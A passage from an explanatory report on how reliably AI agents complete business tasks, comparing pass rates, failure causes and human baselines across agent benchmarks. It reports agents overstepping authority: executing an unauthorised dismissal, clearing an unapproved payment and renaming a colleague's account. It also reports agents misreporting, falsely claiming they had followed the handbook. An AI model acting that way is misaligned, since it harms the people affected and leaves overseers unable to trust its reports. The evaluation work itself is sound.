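C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. The fractions in the last two formulas are the chances that k runs chosen at random all fail or all succeed. The benchmark's score is the average over all its tasks.

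If an agent succeeds in 15 of 20 runs, its pass@1 on that task is 75%. The 20 runs form 190 pairs. Both runs failed in 10 of these pairs, and both succeeded in 105. Pass@2 is therefore 180 ÷ 190, or 95%, and pass^2 is 105 ÷ 190, or 55%.

When k is 20 there is only one way to choose the runs, so the formulas become simple counts. These were GPT-5.4's results in August 2026:

| Measure | What it counts | Score |
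|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 6,628 successes in 10,140 runs | 65.36% |
| pass@20 | 462 of 507 tasks passed at least once | 91.12% |
| pass^20 | 128 of 507 tasks passed all 20 times | 25.25% |

The model never passed the other 45 tasks. Someone selling this agent could quote 91% and a sceptic could quote 25% from the same runs.

The 91% is hard to use in practice, because a hotel has no hidden check to pick out the successful attempt. Li and colleagues also found changes that the task didn't call for, such as duplicate records, in 43% of failed runs. On live records, a second attempt would have to start with those changes in place.

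### Success is concentrated in particular tasks

If GPT-5.4 had the same 65.36% chance of success on every run of every task, independent of the other runs, it would pass a given task all twenty times with a probability of 0.6536^20, or about 0.02%. Among 507 tasks, we would expect at most one such result, but GPT-5.4 passed 128 tasks all twenty times. Failing a task all twenty times would be even less likely, yet this happened on 45 tasks.

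So the chance of success must differ greatly from task to task. GPT-5.4 was dependable on about a quarter of the tasks and hopeless on about a tenth. On the other 334, it succeeded about 61% of the time.

Models with similar average scores can also differ in how consistently they pass the same task. In August, Claude Opus 4.6 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.6 had almost the same pass@1, at 37.91% and 37.66%, but Opus passed 70 tasks every time, while Kimi did so on only 16.

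A firm could run its own recurring tasks many times before deciding which ones to hand to the agent. The agent could take the tasks it always completes, and people could keep the ones it never does. Tasks it completes only sometimes would often go well in a short trial, so the firm could have someone check the records after each run.

Based on Li and colleagues' estimates of model charges, running one task twenty times costs about $1.70 with GPT-5.4 and $6.30 with Claude Opus 5. Most of the expense of testing a task this way would come from building a safe copy of the company's records and agreeing on what a correct result looks like.

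But twenty successes in a row don't prove that a task is safe. An agent that fails 5% of the time will still pass all twenty runs 36% of the time. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%, a firm would need about 300 straight successes. Those runs would cost about $26 in model charges with GPT-5.4, which is worth paying for a task that comes up thousands of times a year.

The firm also has to recognise the safe tasks when they arrive. Sorting tasks by department would be too crude. GPT-5.4 averaged 76% at the retailer and 55% at the consulting firm, so neither department could hand over everything. Sorting by type of request, such as "add a room preference", might work better if the agent's results on a few examples carry over to others of the same type. The twenty runs don't test this because they repeat one exact case.

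### Newer models repeat themselves more

In October 2026 Li and colleagues published a revised paper with newer models. Claude Opus 5 had the highest average, at 66.50%, barely above GPT-5.4's. But its pass^20, the share of tasks it passed in all twenty runs, was 47.53%, or 241 tasks.

| Model | pass@1 | Always passed | Sometimes passed | Never passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 46.28% | 44 | 386 | 77 |
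| GPT-5.4 | 65.36% | 128 | 334 | 45 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.91% | 82 | 358 | 67 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.31% | 231 | 129 | 147 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 32.09% | 70 | 215 | 222 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.50% | 241 | 160 | 106 |

The counts are easier to compare across the two versions than the published pass^20 scores, because the revision describes a different estimate. It raises each task's success rate to the twentieth power, so a task passed 19 times out of 20 earns 0.36 of a point instead of none. This lifts GPT-5.4's pass^20 from 25.25% to 30.62%, although the model still passed the same 128 tasks every time.

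The tasks seem to be the same. Both versions have 507 tasks, and eight of the twelve models tested in August have the same average in the revision. Hugging Face's *ThinkingBox*, a guide to running the benchmark, also sets the official tasks at version 1.0. The revised paper doesn't explain why the other four averages changed. Most moved by about a point, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 37.91% to 32.09%, which makes the improvement from Opus 4.6 to Opus 5 look somewhat larger.

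GPT-6 Astra has a lower average than GPT-5.4, but it passed almost twice as many tasks in all twenty runs and failed more than three times as many in all twenty. Li and colleagues don't establish why. The newer model may interpret a company's rules the same way in every run, sometimes not as the testers intended. The length limit on responses and the medium reasoning effort may also have lowered its scores. The revision doesn't include Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra.

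Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 have nearly equal average success rates, but Opus 5's results are unpredictable on 160 tasks, compared with 334 for GPT-5.4. This makes Opus 5 much more useful to a firm that can sort its tasks by how reliably a model does them. A firm that can't would notice little difference, because about a third of its tasks would fail with either model.

### Where the failed runs went wrong

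Microsoft sorted each failed run into one of four categories. These are the average shares across the models tested in August:

| What went wrong | Share of failed runs |
|---|---|
| A tool returned an error or found nothing, and the agent didn't recover | 77.5% |
| The agent changed a record wrongly | 12.1% |
| The agent gave an incomplete, contradictory or premature answer | 7.9% |
| The agent looked things up but never made the required change | 2.5% |

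The bank employee's access request belongs in the first category. In an example of the second, an insurance customer had already received two payment extensions in a year, the most the company allowed. The agent read this in the records but still granted a third.

Tool errors are a normal part of the work. Opus 5 averaged 1.7 per run, including the runs it passed. When GPT-5.4 upgraded a shopper's membership, for instance, a lookup returned an error because the shopper wasn't a member yet, but the model carried on and completed the upgrade correctly. Errors become a problem when an agent treats a failed step as done, so Microsoft recommends checking the records before reporting success. A firm could build this check into the scaffold without waiting for a better model.

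The 77.5% probably overstates how many failures begin with a tool, because the researchers checked first for an unrecovered tool problem and put any run that had one in that category, whatever else was wrong with it. In the revised paper, the average share is 79.9%. For Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra it is above 96%, so the best models rarely fail in any other way that this method can detect.

### The same models on short programs

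Li and colleagues also ran eight of the models on HumanEval+, a set of 164 short programming exercises, in the same test environment. This is one of the few direct comparisons between coding and office tasks.

| Model | HumanEval+ (pass@1) | Business tasks (pass@1) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 95.24% | 66.50% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 94.76% | 58.31% |
| GPT-5.4 | 93.90% | 65.36% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.15% | 32.09% |
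| o3-pro | 90.73% | 19.31% |

All eight models score above 90% on the exercises, but their scores on the business tasks range from 19% to 67%. GPT-5.4 and the older o3-pro are only three points apart on the exercises but 46 points apart on the business tasks. The models are also much more dependable on the exercises. GPT-5.4 solved 88% of them in all five attempts.

These results are good evidence that near-perfect scores on short programs are a poor guide to how well models handle customer service. They are weaker evidence about coding skill in general, because HumanEval+ is old, easy and nearly saturated, and the models may have seen its problems in training. A harder coding benchmark might predict the business results better.

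Training on business tasks helps. The researchers gave Qwen3.8-27B, a small open model, 187 practice tasks that weren't in the benchmark and rewarded it when the final records were correct. Its average rose from 51.70% to 60.78%, higher than GPT-6 Astra's. Part of the gap between coding and office work may therefore come from what developers have trained their models to do. Where a firm's work leaves records that software can check, developers can train models on it much as they do on code.

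### Four kinds of reliability

Repeating an identical task tests only part of what people usually mean by reliability. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) at Princeton University borrow a broader definition from aviation, nuclear power and other fields in which failures can kill. They divide reliability into four dimensions and measure them in twelve ways.

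- Consistency means that the agent gets similar results, by similar steps and at similar cost, when it repeats a task.
- Robustness means that it still succeeds when a tool breaks, a data format changes or somebody words the request differently.
- Predictability means that its stated confidence is a good guide to whether it has succeeded.
- Safety means that it rarely breaks important constraints and does little harm when it does.

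To measure whether results are consistent, Rabanser and colleagues use a simple formula:

outcome consistency = average over all tasks of (2p − 1)²

Here p is the share of runs in which the agent passes a task. If it passes four runs out of five, p is 0.8 and the task scores 0.6², or 0.36. A task scores 0 if the agent passes it half the time, and 1 if the agent always passes or always fails it.

The formula deliberately separates consistency from ability, so an agent that fails every run can get a perfect score. GPT-6 Astra would score at least 0.75 on ThinkingBox's tasks, because it either always passed or always failed 378 of the 507. It always failed 147 of those 378. A firm would also want to see pass^k, which gives no credit for consistent failure.

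If an agent succeeds on 60% of tasks normally and 54% when the testers make some of its tools fail, its robustness to faults is 54 ÷ 60, or 0.9. To measure predictability, the testers ask the agent after each task how confident it is and compare its answers with its results. If low confidence usually means the agent has failed, it can pass those cases to a person.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. They used two benchmarks, GAIA, which has 165 research tasks involving web pages and files, and τ-bench, in which agents handle requests from airline customers. They used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the rest. Each agent did every task five times, and then again with reworded instructions, faulty tools and altered data formats.

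They found that overall reliability had improved only slightly in 24 months, while accuracy had risen much more. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Agents handled broken tools and changed formats well, but many still did worse when a request was reworded. Newer models were better at judging how often they succeed overall. On GAIA, though, they were no better at telling which of their answers were wrong, and a firm would need to know that to decide which answers to check.

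The overall score leaves out safety, which improved. The newest models broke far fewer of the airline's constraints. The most common violation among all models was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

ThinkingBox shows larger gains in newer models. The number of tasks that OpenAI's models passed on every run rose from 44 with GPT-5.2 to 128 with GPT-5.4 and 231 with GPT-6 Astra, although GPT-5.6 Sol passed only 82. Astra's average score was lower than GPT-5.4's even though it passed more tasks every time. Anthropic's models went from 70 with Opus 4.6 to 241 with Opus 5. The finding that reliability has barely improved is probably out of date for repeated service tasks, but ThinkingBox doesn't measure how well the newer models handle reworded rules or judge their own work.

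Rabanser and colleagues point out that coding assistants became popular despite uneven results because a programmer looks at the code before using it. An agent that released payments on its own would have no such reviewer.

### Why the same request gets different results

Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, studied why an agent that can do a task doesn't always do it. They used OSWorld, in which agents operate ordinary desktop programs. GPT-5, a 2025 model running in a scaffold called Agent S3, succeeded at least once in ten runs on about 78% of tasks (pass@10) and in all ten runs on about 36% (pass^10). Its results therefore varied between runs on roughly four tasks in ten.

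One obvious possible cause of this inconsistency is the randomness in how models choose their words, which developers can switch off. When the researchers did this with three small open models, two became more reliable and one became less so, but all three still failed to repeat many of their successes. Cosmetic changes to the desktop can also make a model less reliable. When the testers made such changes, the share of tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed three times in a row fell from 61% to 56%.

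Clearer instructions helped more. In one version, the researchers rewrote the requests to state exactly what counted as success. In another, they kept the original requests but let a simulated user explain what was wrong after a failed attempt, with up to five retries.

| Share of tasks completed three times in a row | Original request | Clearer request | Retries with an explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
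| GPT-5 | 45.4% | 57.6% | 63.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.2% | 67.3% | 70.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 35.7% | 38.2% | 63.4% |

Retries helped less when the agent learned only that it had failed. Kimi K2.5, for example, then reached 49.6%. Some failures that look like unreliability are evidently reasonable but wrong guesses about what a vague request meant. A firm can reduce these failures by writing clearer instructions or answering the agent's questions.

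The gains would probably be smaller in an office. The researchers took the clearer wording from the program that grades the tasks, and the simulated user could see the grading results. A manager has no such program and may realise a request was vague only after seeing the wrong result.

Many firms deal with inconsistent work by writing down the procedure that has worked best. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues tried this with agents by extracting a plan from each agent's earlier attempts, giving it to the agent for the next ones and then revising it. With the clearer requests, GPT-5's rate of three successes in a row rose from 57.6% to 65.1% after two rounds, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's fell slightly, from 67.3% to 66.2%. A firm would therefore have to test whether a written procedure helps the model it uses.

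## Office work under company rules: HANDBOOK.md, ShellBench and ORGWorld

Companies write procedures down partly to keep work consistent and partly to forbid certain actions, such as releasing a payment that no manager has approved. That rule won't appear in the supplier's email asking for the money, so an agent in the payables department would have to find it, realise that it applied, and keep to it while people asked for other things.

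Early tests in simulated offices barely covered this. TheAgentCompany, released in 2024, simulates a software company with internal websites, a chat program and colleagues. It has 175 tasks, and agents earn partial credit for each checkpoint they reach. When one agent couldn't find the person it needed in the chat program, it renamed another user to match, according to Warehouse Automation's *Worst Employees You'll Never Hire*, a repost of a Carnegie Mellon University article.

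*HANDBOOK.md* (Panavas, Minus and colleagues, 2026) reports that the strongest agents complete under a third of TheAgentCompany's tasks. It cites the original TheAgentCompany paper for this, so the figure probably describes models from 2024 or 2025. TheAgentCompany has no company handbook, so no written rule forbids actions that most firms would object to, such as renaming a colleague.

### A new handbook for every task

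Panavas and colleagues work for Surge AI, which supplies data for training models. Their benchmark, HANDBOOK.md, has 65 tasks at ten fictional companies in finance, medical billing, insurance, logistics and human resources. The companies' handbooks are 20 to 124 pages long. The requests are short, and some are little more than an instruction to deal with the day's unread emails according to the handbook.

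Experts from each industry adapted real policies into ten basic handbooks. For each task, the test's builders then changed some of the rules that decide the outcome, such as who may authorise a dismissal or how large an expense must be to need a manager's approval. An agent that had memorised one version would therefore get the next one wrong.

In one task, an employee of the fictional Crestwood University asks the agent to put exit interviews in a colleague's calendar for everyone who is due one. The agent has to identify these people from a 41-page handbook and a board of tickets about departing staff. The handbook's author has changed part of the procedure in an email, which takes precedence. The interviews also have to fit constraints sent in by the departing employees, and the employee making the request has ruled out today and tomorrow.

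The correct result is three new events in a calendar that already holds 283. A program checks that the right interviews appear at the right times, that the calendar has exactly 286 events, that the mailbox still has its original seven messages, and that the tickets haven't changed. An agent that scheduled all three interviews correctly but also left a helpful comment on a ticket would fail.

Each task has about 13 requirements of this kind, and 28% of them forbid something. A run passes only if the agent meets every requirement. Panavas and colleagues tested 20 models in 30 configurations, some of which differ only in how much the model reasons before it acts. They ran each configuration four times on every task.

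| Model (July 2026 results, best setting) | Runs passed |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 23.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 21.9% |
| Grok 4.5 | 15.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 11.2% |

A month earlier, the best score had been 21.9%. Anthropic and OpenAI have released stronger models since July, so 36.2% is probably well below what the best agent could score now.

The pass rate also doesn't show how much of each job the agents did. If the graders had forgiven one missed requirement per run, Opus 4.8 would have passed about 46% of the time, so roughly three in ten of its failed runs missed only one requirement. GPT-5.5 had almost the same strict score, 21.5%, but its score would have risen only to about 32%, so its failed runs usually missed more than one requirement.

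A single fault can still be serious. Panavas and colleagues say the missing requirement was often an approval, a hold or a limit on what the agent was supposed to touch.

### How agents broke the rules

Panavas and colleagues read the records of failed runs and describe several recurring mistakes. They don't say how often each occurred, but the cases are specific enough to show what a firm would have to guard against.

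One handbook allows only the HR director and the employee relations specialist to authorise a dismissal. The vice president of administration emails the agent, ordering it to dismiss an employee immediately. The agent should wait and refer the matter to one of the two authorised people. In every run the researchers examined, GPT-5.5 carried out the dismissal. It cut off the employee's access, requested their final pay and announced the departure to colleagues. In one run, it searched for written authorisation from the director or the specialist, found none, and went ahead.

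A nervous new employee might also obey a vice president, which is one reason firms write down who may give such an order. But an employee who had just looked for the authorisation and not found it would be much more likely to stop and ask.

In the next case, a finance department holds some transactions in a temporary account until somebody works out where they belong, and any such item over $5,000 needs a manager's approval in a particular chat channel. For one $7,500 item, the approval came from the junior analyst who had incurred the expense. Claude Opus 4.8 flagged the item and looked up five users to find out who had approved it. But in its reasoning it mistook the analyst for the company's finance controller, and it cleared the item. It then told the real controller that every large item had documented approval.

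Panavas and colleagues count this as a check that the agent made and then ignored. The agent also lost a detail it had already retrieved, the analyst's correct role. A firm that looked only at the agent's actions would see a careful search for the approver and might reasonably trust the conclusion.

Sometimes the agent skips the check. In a pharmacy task, the handbook allows a request to the insurer only if the patient's laboratory results are less than six months old. The results in the folder were one day too old, and the collection date was in the file's name. Gemini 3.5 Flash never opened the file, but it sent the request and reported that it had strictly followed the procedure.

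Almost every failed run ended with a false report like that one, in which the agent confidently stated that it had followed the handbook, often citing the sections it had broken. *AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026) found similar false reports in tasks that span several business programs. Shepard and Salimans built the benchmark at Zapier, which sells software for automating such work. Claude Opus 4.7 declared success in 72% of the tasks it failed, GPT-5.4 in 84% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 91%.

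### When the right answer is to stop

Several HANDBOOK.md tasks require the agent to put the work on hold and tell the right person. Agents can find this difficult even when the request is impossible. *EnterpriseOps-Gym* (Malay, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) included 30 tasks that could not be completed because a company policy forbade the action or the agent lacked a necessary tool. The best of the 14 models tested, all from March 2026 or earlier, refused without leaving unwanted changes behind 53.9% of the time.

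More reasoning does not reliably improve scores. On HANDBOOK.md, a higher reasoning setting raised Fable 5's score by two points, left GPT-5.5's unchanged and lowered that of the Chinese model GLM 5.2 by almost three. Panavas and colleagues think the models treat the handbook as just another document they have read, and that its influence fades as the work goes on. They inferred this from the transcripts but did not test it, for example by reminding an agent of the relevant rule just before it acted.

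They recommend enforcing the most important rules outside the model. For example, payment software could refuse to clear any item over $5,000 unless a listed manager had approved it. It would then not matter if the agent confused an analyst with the controller.

Software of this kind would have prevented several of the failures above, but the agents in HANDBOOK.md had none. A firm with good controls could therefore use an agent more safely than one would expect from the 36.2%. But the controls only work for rules about things a program can check, such as amounts, dates and names. It is hard to write a program that enforces "refer anything unusual to your supervisor", and somebody still has to sort out each blocked payment.

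### Everyday requests in cluttered folders

*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 100 tasks modelled on more than ten million requests to personal AI assistants. The median request is 43 words long and comes with a workspace of 188 files, such as emails, receipts, calendars and spreadsheets. Some files are out of date or contradict each other, and a few are phishing emails. The OpenClaw Foundation, which led the project, also maintains OpenClaw, one of the five scaffolds tested.

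*Introducing ShellBench, the benchmark for real-world tasks* (Koc, 2026) presented the first results in November, covering 12 models and 53,100 runs. A larger December version covers 19 models and 84,600 runs, and its leading scores are the same. Averaged over the scaffolds and three reasoning settings, GPT-6 Astra passed 62.5% of runs, Claude Fable 5.2 passed 61.9% and GPT-6.1 Sol passed 61.4%. At the highest reasoning setting alone, the newer GPT-6.2 Astra had the best pass rate, at 66.4%.

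GPT-6 Astra passed 75.1% of tasks at least once in three attempts and 48.8% in all three. This gap between pass@k and pass^k is similar to the one in ThinkingBox. Koc notes that some of the variation may come from the AI judge, which graded each run only once.

The failures were often less serious than one would expect from a pass rate of 62.5%. In one task, the agent has to choose a restaurant for a group. A saved listing shows one place as open, but an email says it has a private event that evening. Agents chose the right restaurant in 828 of 846 runs, but passed only 220. The request also required them to name all the files that supported their recommendation, and in 518 runs, failing to do so was the only fault.

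Missing references matter much more to an auditor than to somebody planning a dinner, because a firm may have to show why it made a payment even if the amount is right. Of the 100 tasks, 77 require the agent to name sources, so missing references probably account for a fair part of the failures. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *OpenClaw offers an agent reality check*, reports that 51% of failures in the November results involved leaving something out, and that in 87% of those cases the agent had already collected the information. A firm might reduce such omissions by adding a final checklist to the scaffold.

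ShellBench also grades safety, for example whether the agent keeps private information out of an email. Radar Digital's *ShellBench* (2026) reports a safety failure rate of 15.7% for the November runs, and the December paper reports 17.1%. The agent failed a safety requirement in 11.2% of the 40,871 December runs that met all the non-safety requirements, which is perhaps the more useful figure for a firm.

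A run can fail on safety without the agent causing harm, so these figures don't show that agents caused harm in one run out of six. In one task, a plan fails on safety if it doesn't allow for collecting a child from school, and 646 of 846 runs failed a requirement about this. The AI judge also makes mistakes. Human reviewers agreed with only 10 of the 17 safety failures they rechecked, and found three failures among 84 passes. Passes are so much more common that even a small share of missed failures could offset the wrongly marked ones, so the true rate could be higher or lower than 17.1%.

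All the tasks come from people's private lives. Koc told Rubio-Licht that agents that can handle personal use will also be more effective in companies. That seems plausible for finding the current version of a document among old ones, but less so for handling approvals and limits of authority, because someone who asks an assistant to plan a dinner can usually choose the restaurant without anyone's approval.

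For a firm choosing among the best models, the choice of scaffold may matter as much as the choice of model. Among the five leading models, the typical spread in scores was 7.9 points across models in the same scaffold and 9.6 points across scaffolds for the same model. GPT-6 Astra, for example, scored 65.3% in the Pi scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code.

### Longer jobs on an ordinary desktop

A model's score can depend heavily on the size of the tasks, as results on OSWorld show. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) reports that by June 2026 Claude Opus 4.8 had reached 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified, an edition of the original test. The researchers thought this score overstated agents' ability, because the tasks were short and seldom involved more than two programs. They wrote 108 longer tasks, which take a person a median of about 1.6 hours, and the same model completed 20.6% of them.

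Claude Opus 4.7 needed an average of 318 tool calls per task on the new tasks, compared with about 30 on the old ones. *OSWorld 2.0* reports that most failures came from agents losing track of constraints, missing information that arrived partway through, guessing when they could have asked, and skipping checks, rather than from clicking the wrong button or writing bad code. Completion fell almost to zero on the longest tasks. On the Remote Labor Index, longer projects were no harder than short ones, but those projects ranged from jewellery designs to web games. Length seems to matter more when the work is of one kind and each step depends on the last.

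Like Agents' Last Exam, OSWorld 2.0 has both a pass rate and an average score with partial credit. A task counts towards the pass rate only if the agent passes every checkpoint, according to Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0* page. The second row below comes from Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard.

| Model | Tasks completed in full | Partial score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (June 2026) | 20.6% | 54.8% |
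| Claude Opus 5 (August 2026) | 44.3% | 77.7% |

Full completion more than doubled between these two models, so progress on long desktop work has been quick by either measure. The original OSWorld also allows partial credit, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *OSWorld* page, so stricter grading may explain some of the drop from 83.5% to 20.6%.

The difference between partial scores and full completion affects how to interpret a November 2026 score of 89.3% on OSWorld 2.1, a later version. If it is a partial score, it is a moderate increase from 77.7%. If it is the share of tasks completed in full, either that share has doubled again in about three months or the new version is easier. The first explanation requires the smallest jump, but that doesn't prove it is correct.

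OSWorld 2.0 tasks average about 27 checkpoints. If all checkpoints counted equally, an agent that passed 24 of 27 on every task would get a partial score of about 89% without completing any task.

### A nine-hour day with 15 colleagues

Office workers seldom have only one task at a time. Microsoft's *CORPGEN advances AI agents for real work* reports that the completion rate of leading computer-using agents fell from an already low 16.7% to 8.7% when they had to manage many connected tasks at once. These results are from early 2026.

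*ORGWorld* (Wong, 2026), published in December, is a much more demanding version. An agent works a full nine-hour day in each of 56 simulated companies. The agent has nine business systems, a company handbook and 15 simulated colleagues. Besides its routine duties, it must advance a project that involves several departments and includes work only colleagues can do. New events arrive during the day and may change what is most urgent.

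An agent in a payables department, for instance, might have to enter invoices by noon and set up a new supplier by the end of the day. Only the legal department can approve the supplier's contract. The agent would have to request approval early, enter the invoices while it waited, remember to follow up with the lawyers, and keep the supplier out of the system until the contract was approved.

Programs check the business results, the deadlines and whether the agent did anything forbidden. A day counts as solved only if the agent fulfilled every duty and did nothing forbidden.

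Claude Fable 5.2 solved 39 of the 56 days (69.6%), and Gemini 4 Carbon solved 31 (55.4%). Thirteen of the 18 models solved fewer than 20%.

This is the best evidence so far that a language model can do administrative work without supervision. In most of the simulated days, Fable 5.2 did everything it was supposed to do, on time, without breaking a rule. Five months earlier, the best model on HANDBOOK.md had failed nearly two runs in three. The two benchmarks are too different to show how much models improved, but the December results weaken any argument from the July figures that agents can't follow company rules.

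The result also suggests that depending on colleagues doesn't always make agents fail. In SWE-CoWork, Xuan found that the leading models completed fewer than 8% of programming assignments in a company with simulated colleagues. Fable 5.2 did far better in ORGWorld, although it also had to wait for other people's work. The two tests used different models, and writing thousands of lines of code leaves far more room for small mistakes than a day of office duties.

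The large gap between Fable 5.2 and most of the other models may come from fairly small differences in how well they handle each duty. If a day has 20 independent duties, a model that gets each one right 98.2% of the time will solve about 70% of days, and one that gets each right 92.3% of the time will solve 20%.

An agent with the best score, 69.6%, would get through a five-day week without a failure about 16% of the time, if one day's result doesn't affect the next. In an average week, it would miss a duty or do something forbidden on one or two days. A day counts as failed whether the agent replies late to a colleague or makes an unauthorised payment, so the score doesn't measure how much those failures would cost a firm.

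The sample is also only 56 days, so Fable 5.2's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 57% to 80%. The eight-day difference between Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon could be partly luck.

### What a simulated office leaves out

ORGWorld's 15 simulated colleagues behave more predictably than real ones would. *CoworkerBench* (2026), which compares benchmarks that use simulated people, notes that ORGWorld's makers wrote scripts for the colleagues to follow. Scripts are useful in a test because they give every model the same colleagues. But a real colleague may misread a message, promise something and forget it, or mention in passing that the supplier has changed its bank.

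Simulated companies also tend to have little history. *WorkWorlds* (2026) criticizes TheAgentCompany and EnterpriseOps-Gym for this. They contain the systems and data that the tasks need, but no history of earlier operations and no employees who see the same events differently. In a real payables department, one supplier may get paid early because of an agreement that somebody made three years ago and never wrote down.

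ORGWorld has a handbook and a full day of events, but each day takes place at a different company, so the agent never has to deal with the consequences of its own work. If it files an invoice where nobody will find it, the day ends before anyone looks. The test therefore can't show whether small faults would accumulate over a month, or whether the agent would get better as it learned how the company worked. Human employees normally do get better this way, so giving the agent 56 first days may make the test harder for it in this one respect.

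### How well would a person do?

Wong concludes that today's agents are substantially less reliable than autonomous office work requires. This conclusion is difficult to judge without knowing how reliable people are, and Wong's summary of the results gives no human score. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that meaningful comparisons between people and AI require rigorous human baselines, and that researchers should disclose how they obtained them.

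The other office benchmarks don't show how often human employees would succeed either. Panavas and colleagues report no score for human employees on HANDBOOK.md, and the people in the ShellBench study reviewed tasks and grades. OSWorld 2.0 reports a typical human completion time of 1.6 hours, but not how many people would pass all 27 checkpoints. For EnterpriseOps-Gym, the task writers carried out each task by hand to produce a reference solution. This shows that a careful expert can do the work with as much preparation as needed, but not how reliably an ordinary employee would do it under normal working conditions.

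A fair human comparison for ORGWorld would be office workers using the same nine systems and handbook, working with colleagues they had never met, and graded by the same rule. Many of them would probably miss something. People with a year's experience at the company would do better, but an agent might also do better if it could consult a year of the company's records.

A human score would change how a firm interprets Fable 5.2's 69.6%. If experienced staff solved 95% of the days, the agent would be about six times as likely as them to fail on a given day. If they solved 70%, it would already be as dependable as them, at least by this measure. Even then, the firm would have to ask who would notice the agent's mistakes. Offices can tolerate imperfect work because colleagues query an odd invoice or remember that a reply is overdue, and an agent that reports every failed day as a success makes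 mistakes harder to catch.

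## Epoch AI's attempt to automate its own jobs

A firm can judge an AI agent by the standard it applies to its own staff, without relying on a benchmark's makers to measure how well people do the work. Epoch AI began doing this in February 2026, when Anson Ho, one of its senior researchers, tried to get AI agents to do his job.

### A researcher tries to hand over three tasks

In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), Ho explains why he didn't rely on benchmarks. GPT-5.2 had already matched professionals on GDPval, but the economic effects of AI were still small. He thought this was because testers choose tidy tasks with clear answers so that they can run and grade benchmarks quickly and often. He gave up some rigour to test three untidy tasks. He spent 30 to 60 minutes on each and counted it as done only if he would use the result himself.

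| Task | Result in February 2026 | Ho's chance of success by the end of 2026 | Even chance of success by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuild an interactive web page for an economic model | Works, but gives wrong figures and lacks features | 10% | late 2027 |
| Write an article from supplied data, with two rounds of comments | Readable, but easier to rewrite than to fix | 5% | late 2028 or early 2029 |
| Move a finished article from Google Docs to two websites | Moves the main text to one site and garbles the footnotes | 10% | mid-2028 |

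The web page belongs to GATE, Epoch's model of how AI automation might affect the economy. The model has more than forty parameters, which visitors can change to see how the graphs respond. Claude Code had the research paper, the original page and a description of every graph it had to build. Like the engineers who moved whole programs into new languages, it had an old version to check the new one against. It soon produced a working site, but many of the site's forecasts were far from the original's.

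For the article, Claude Opus 4.5 had to write up a survey of how well people had forecast AI progress. Its first draft had no graphs and skipped some of the survey's questions. It also gave reasons why forecasters had underestimated progress in cybersecurity, but Ho could find no justification for them. He sent it about forty comments over two rounds. The next versions had graphs and links, but also new mistakes, and he decided he would be better off starting again.

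Publishing an article is dull and takes a person about two hours. Claude, working through a browser extension, struggled even to copy the text. ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser agent, copied the main text into the newsletter service Substack but made up the footnotes. At one point its cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the post to more than ten thousand subscribers.

Ho based his forecast for publishing partly on METR's time horizons. The horizons for work done by looking at a screen and clicking were 40 to 100 times shorter than METR's headline figures, so a headline horizon of five hours would correspond to three to seven and a half minutes. These shorter horizons were doubling about twice a year. At that rate they would reach two hours between early and late 2028, and Ho guessed mid-2028.

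Progress has probably been faster than that. By August 2026 Claude Opus 5 was completing 44% of the desktop tasks in OSWorld 2.0, which take a person a median of 1.6 hours. Those tasks differ from Ho's, but the result makes his forecast date for publishing look rather late.

Ho expected writing to take longest to automate, although he finds it easier than building the web page. Good writing is hard to measure, so it is hard to train for, and there is less money in it. He counts about 1.7 million software engineering jobs in the United States at a median of $133,000, and about 350,000 writing jobs at around $70,000, which makes the wage bill for software roughly nine times as large. This is a reason to expect uneven progress across a firm's work, even if the neglected tasks are not especially difficult for a model.

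Ho didn't expect to lose his job by 2029 either. The three tasks are only part of it, and when a model takes over one part, the person moves on to whatever now limits the work. For example, Epoch's staff write questions before podcast interviews. If Claude wrote better questions, the staff would still have to understand them and ask good follow-ups. He thinks people who reason that a job "is just" some task will predict its automation too early, because they often find out what else the job involves only once that task is automated.

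### Eleven tasks with a new hire's briefing

Epoch published a larger version of the test, called the Epoch Automation Reports, in October. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes it as a collection of tasks Epoch's staff do regularly. A model has to gather context and use tools much as an employee would, whereas benchmarks such as GDPval are self-contained.

Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that six models each attempted 11 tasks from five areas of Epoch's work: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers, and research design. Each model got about as much context as a new employee, along with its own workspace and Google account. It had one try at each task and no help from anyone.

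Epoch graded the results with rubrics based on the criteria it would use to judge an employee's work. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over to a model. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%. If an employee had submitted any of this work, Epoch would have rejected it or sent it back for revision.

The leading models did better at coding and data analysis, where the task was clearly defined, than at inferring a pattern from examples, designing an informative experiment or interpreting its results. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, struggled even with the well-defined tasks.

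### Two charts and an experiment

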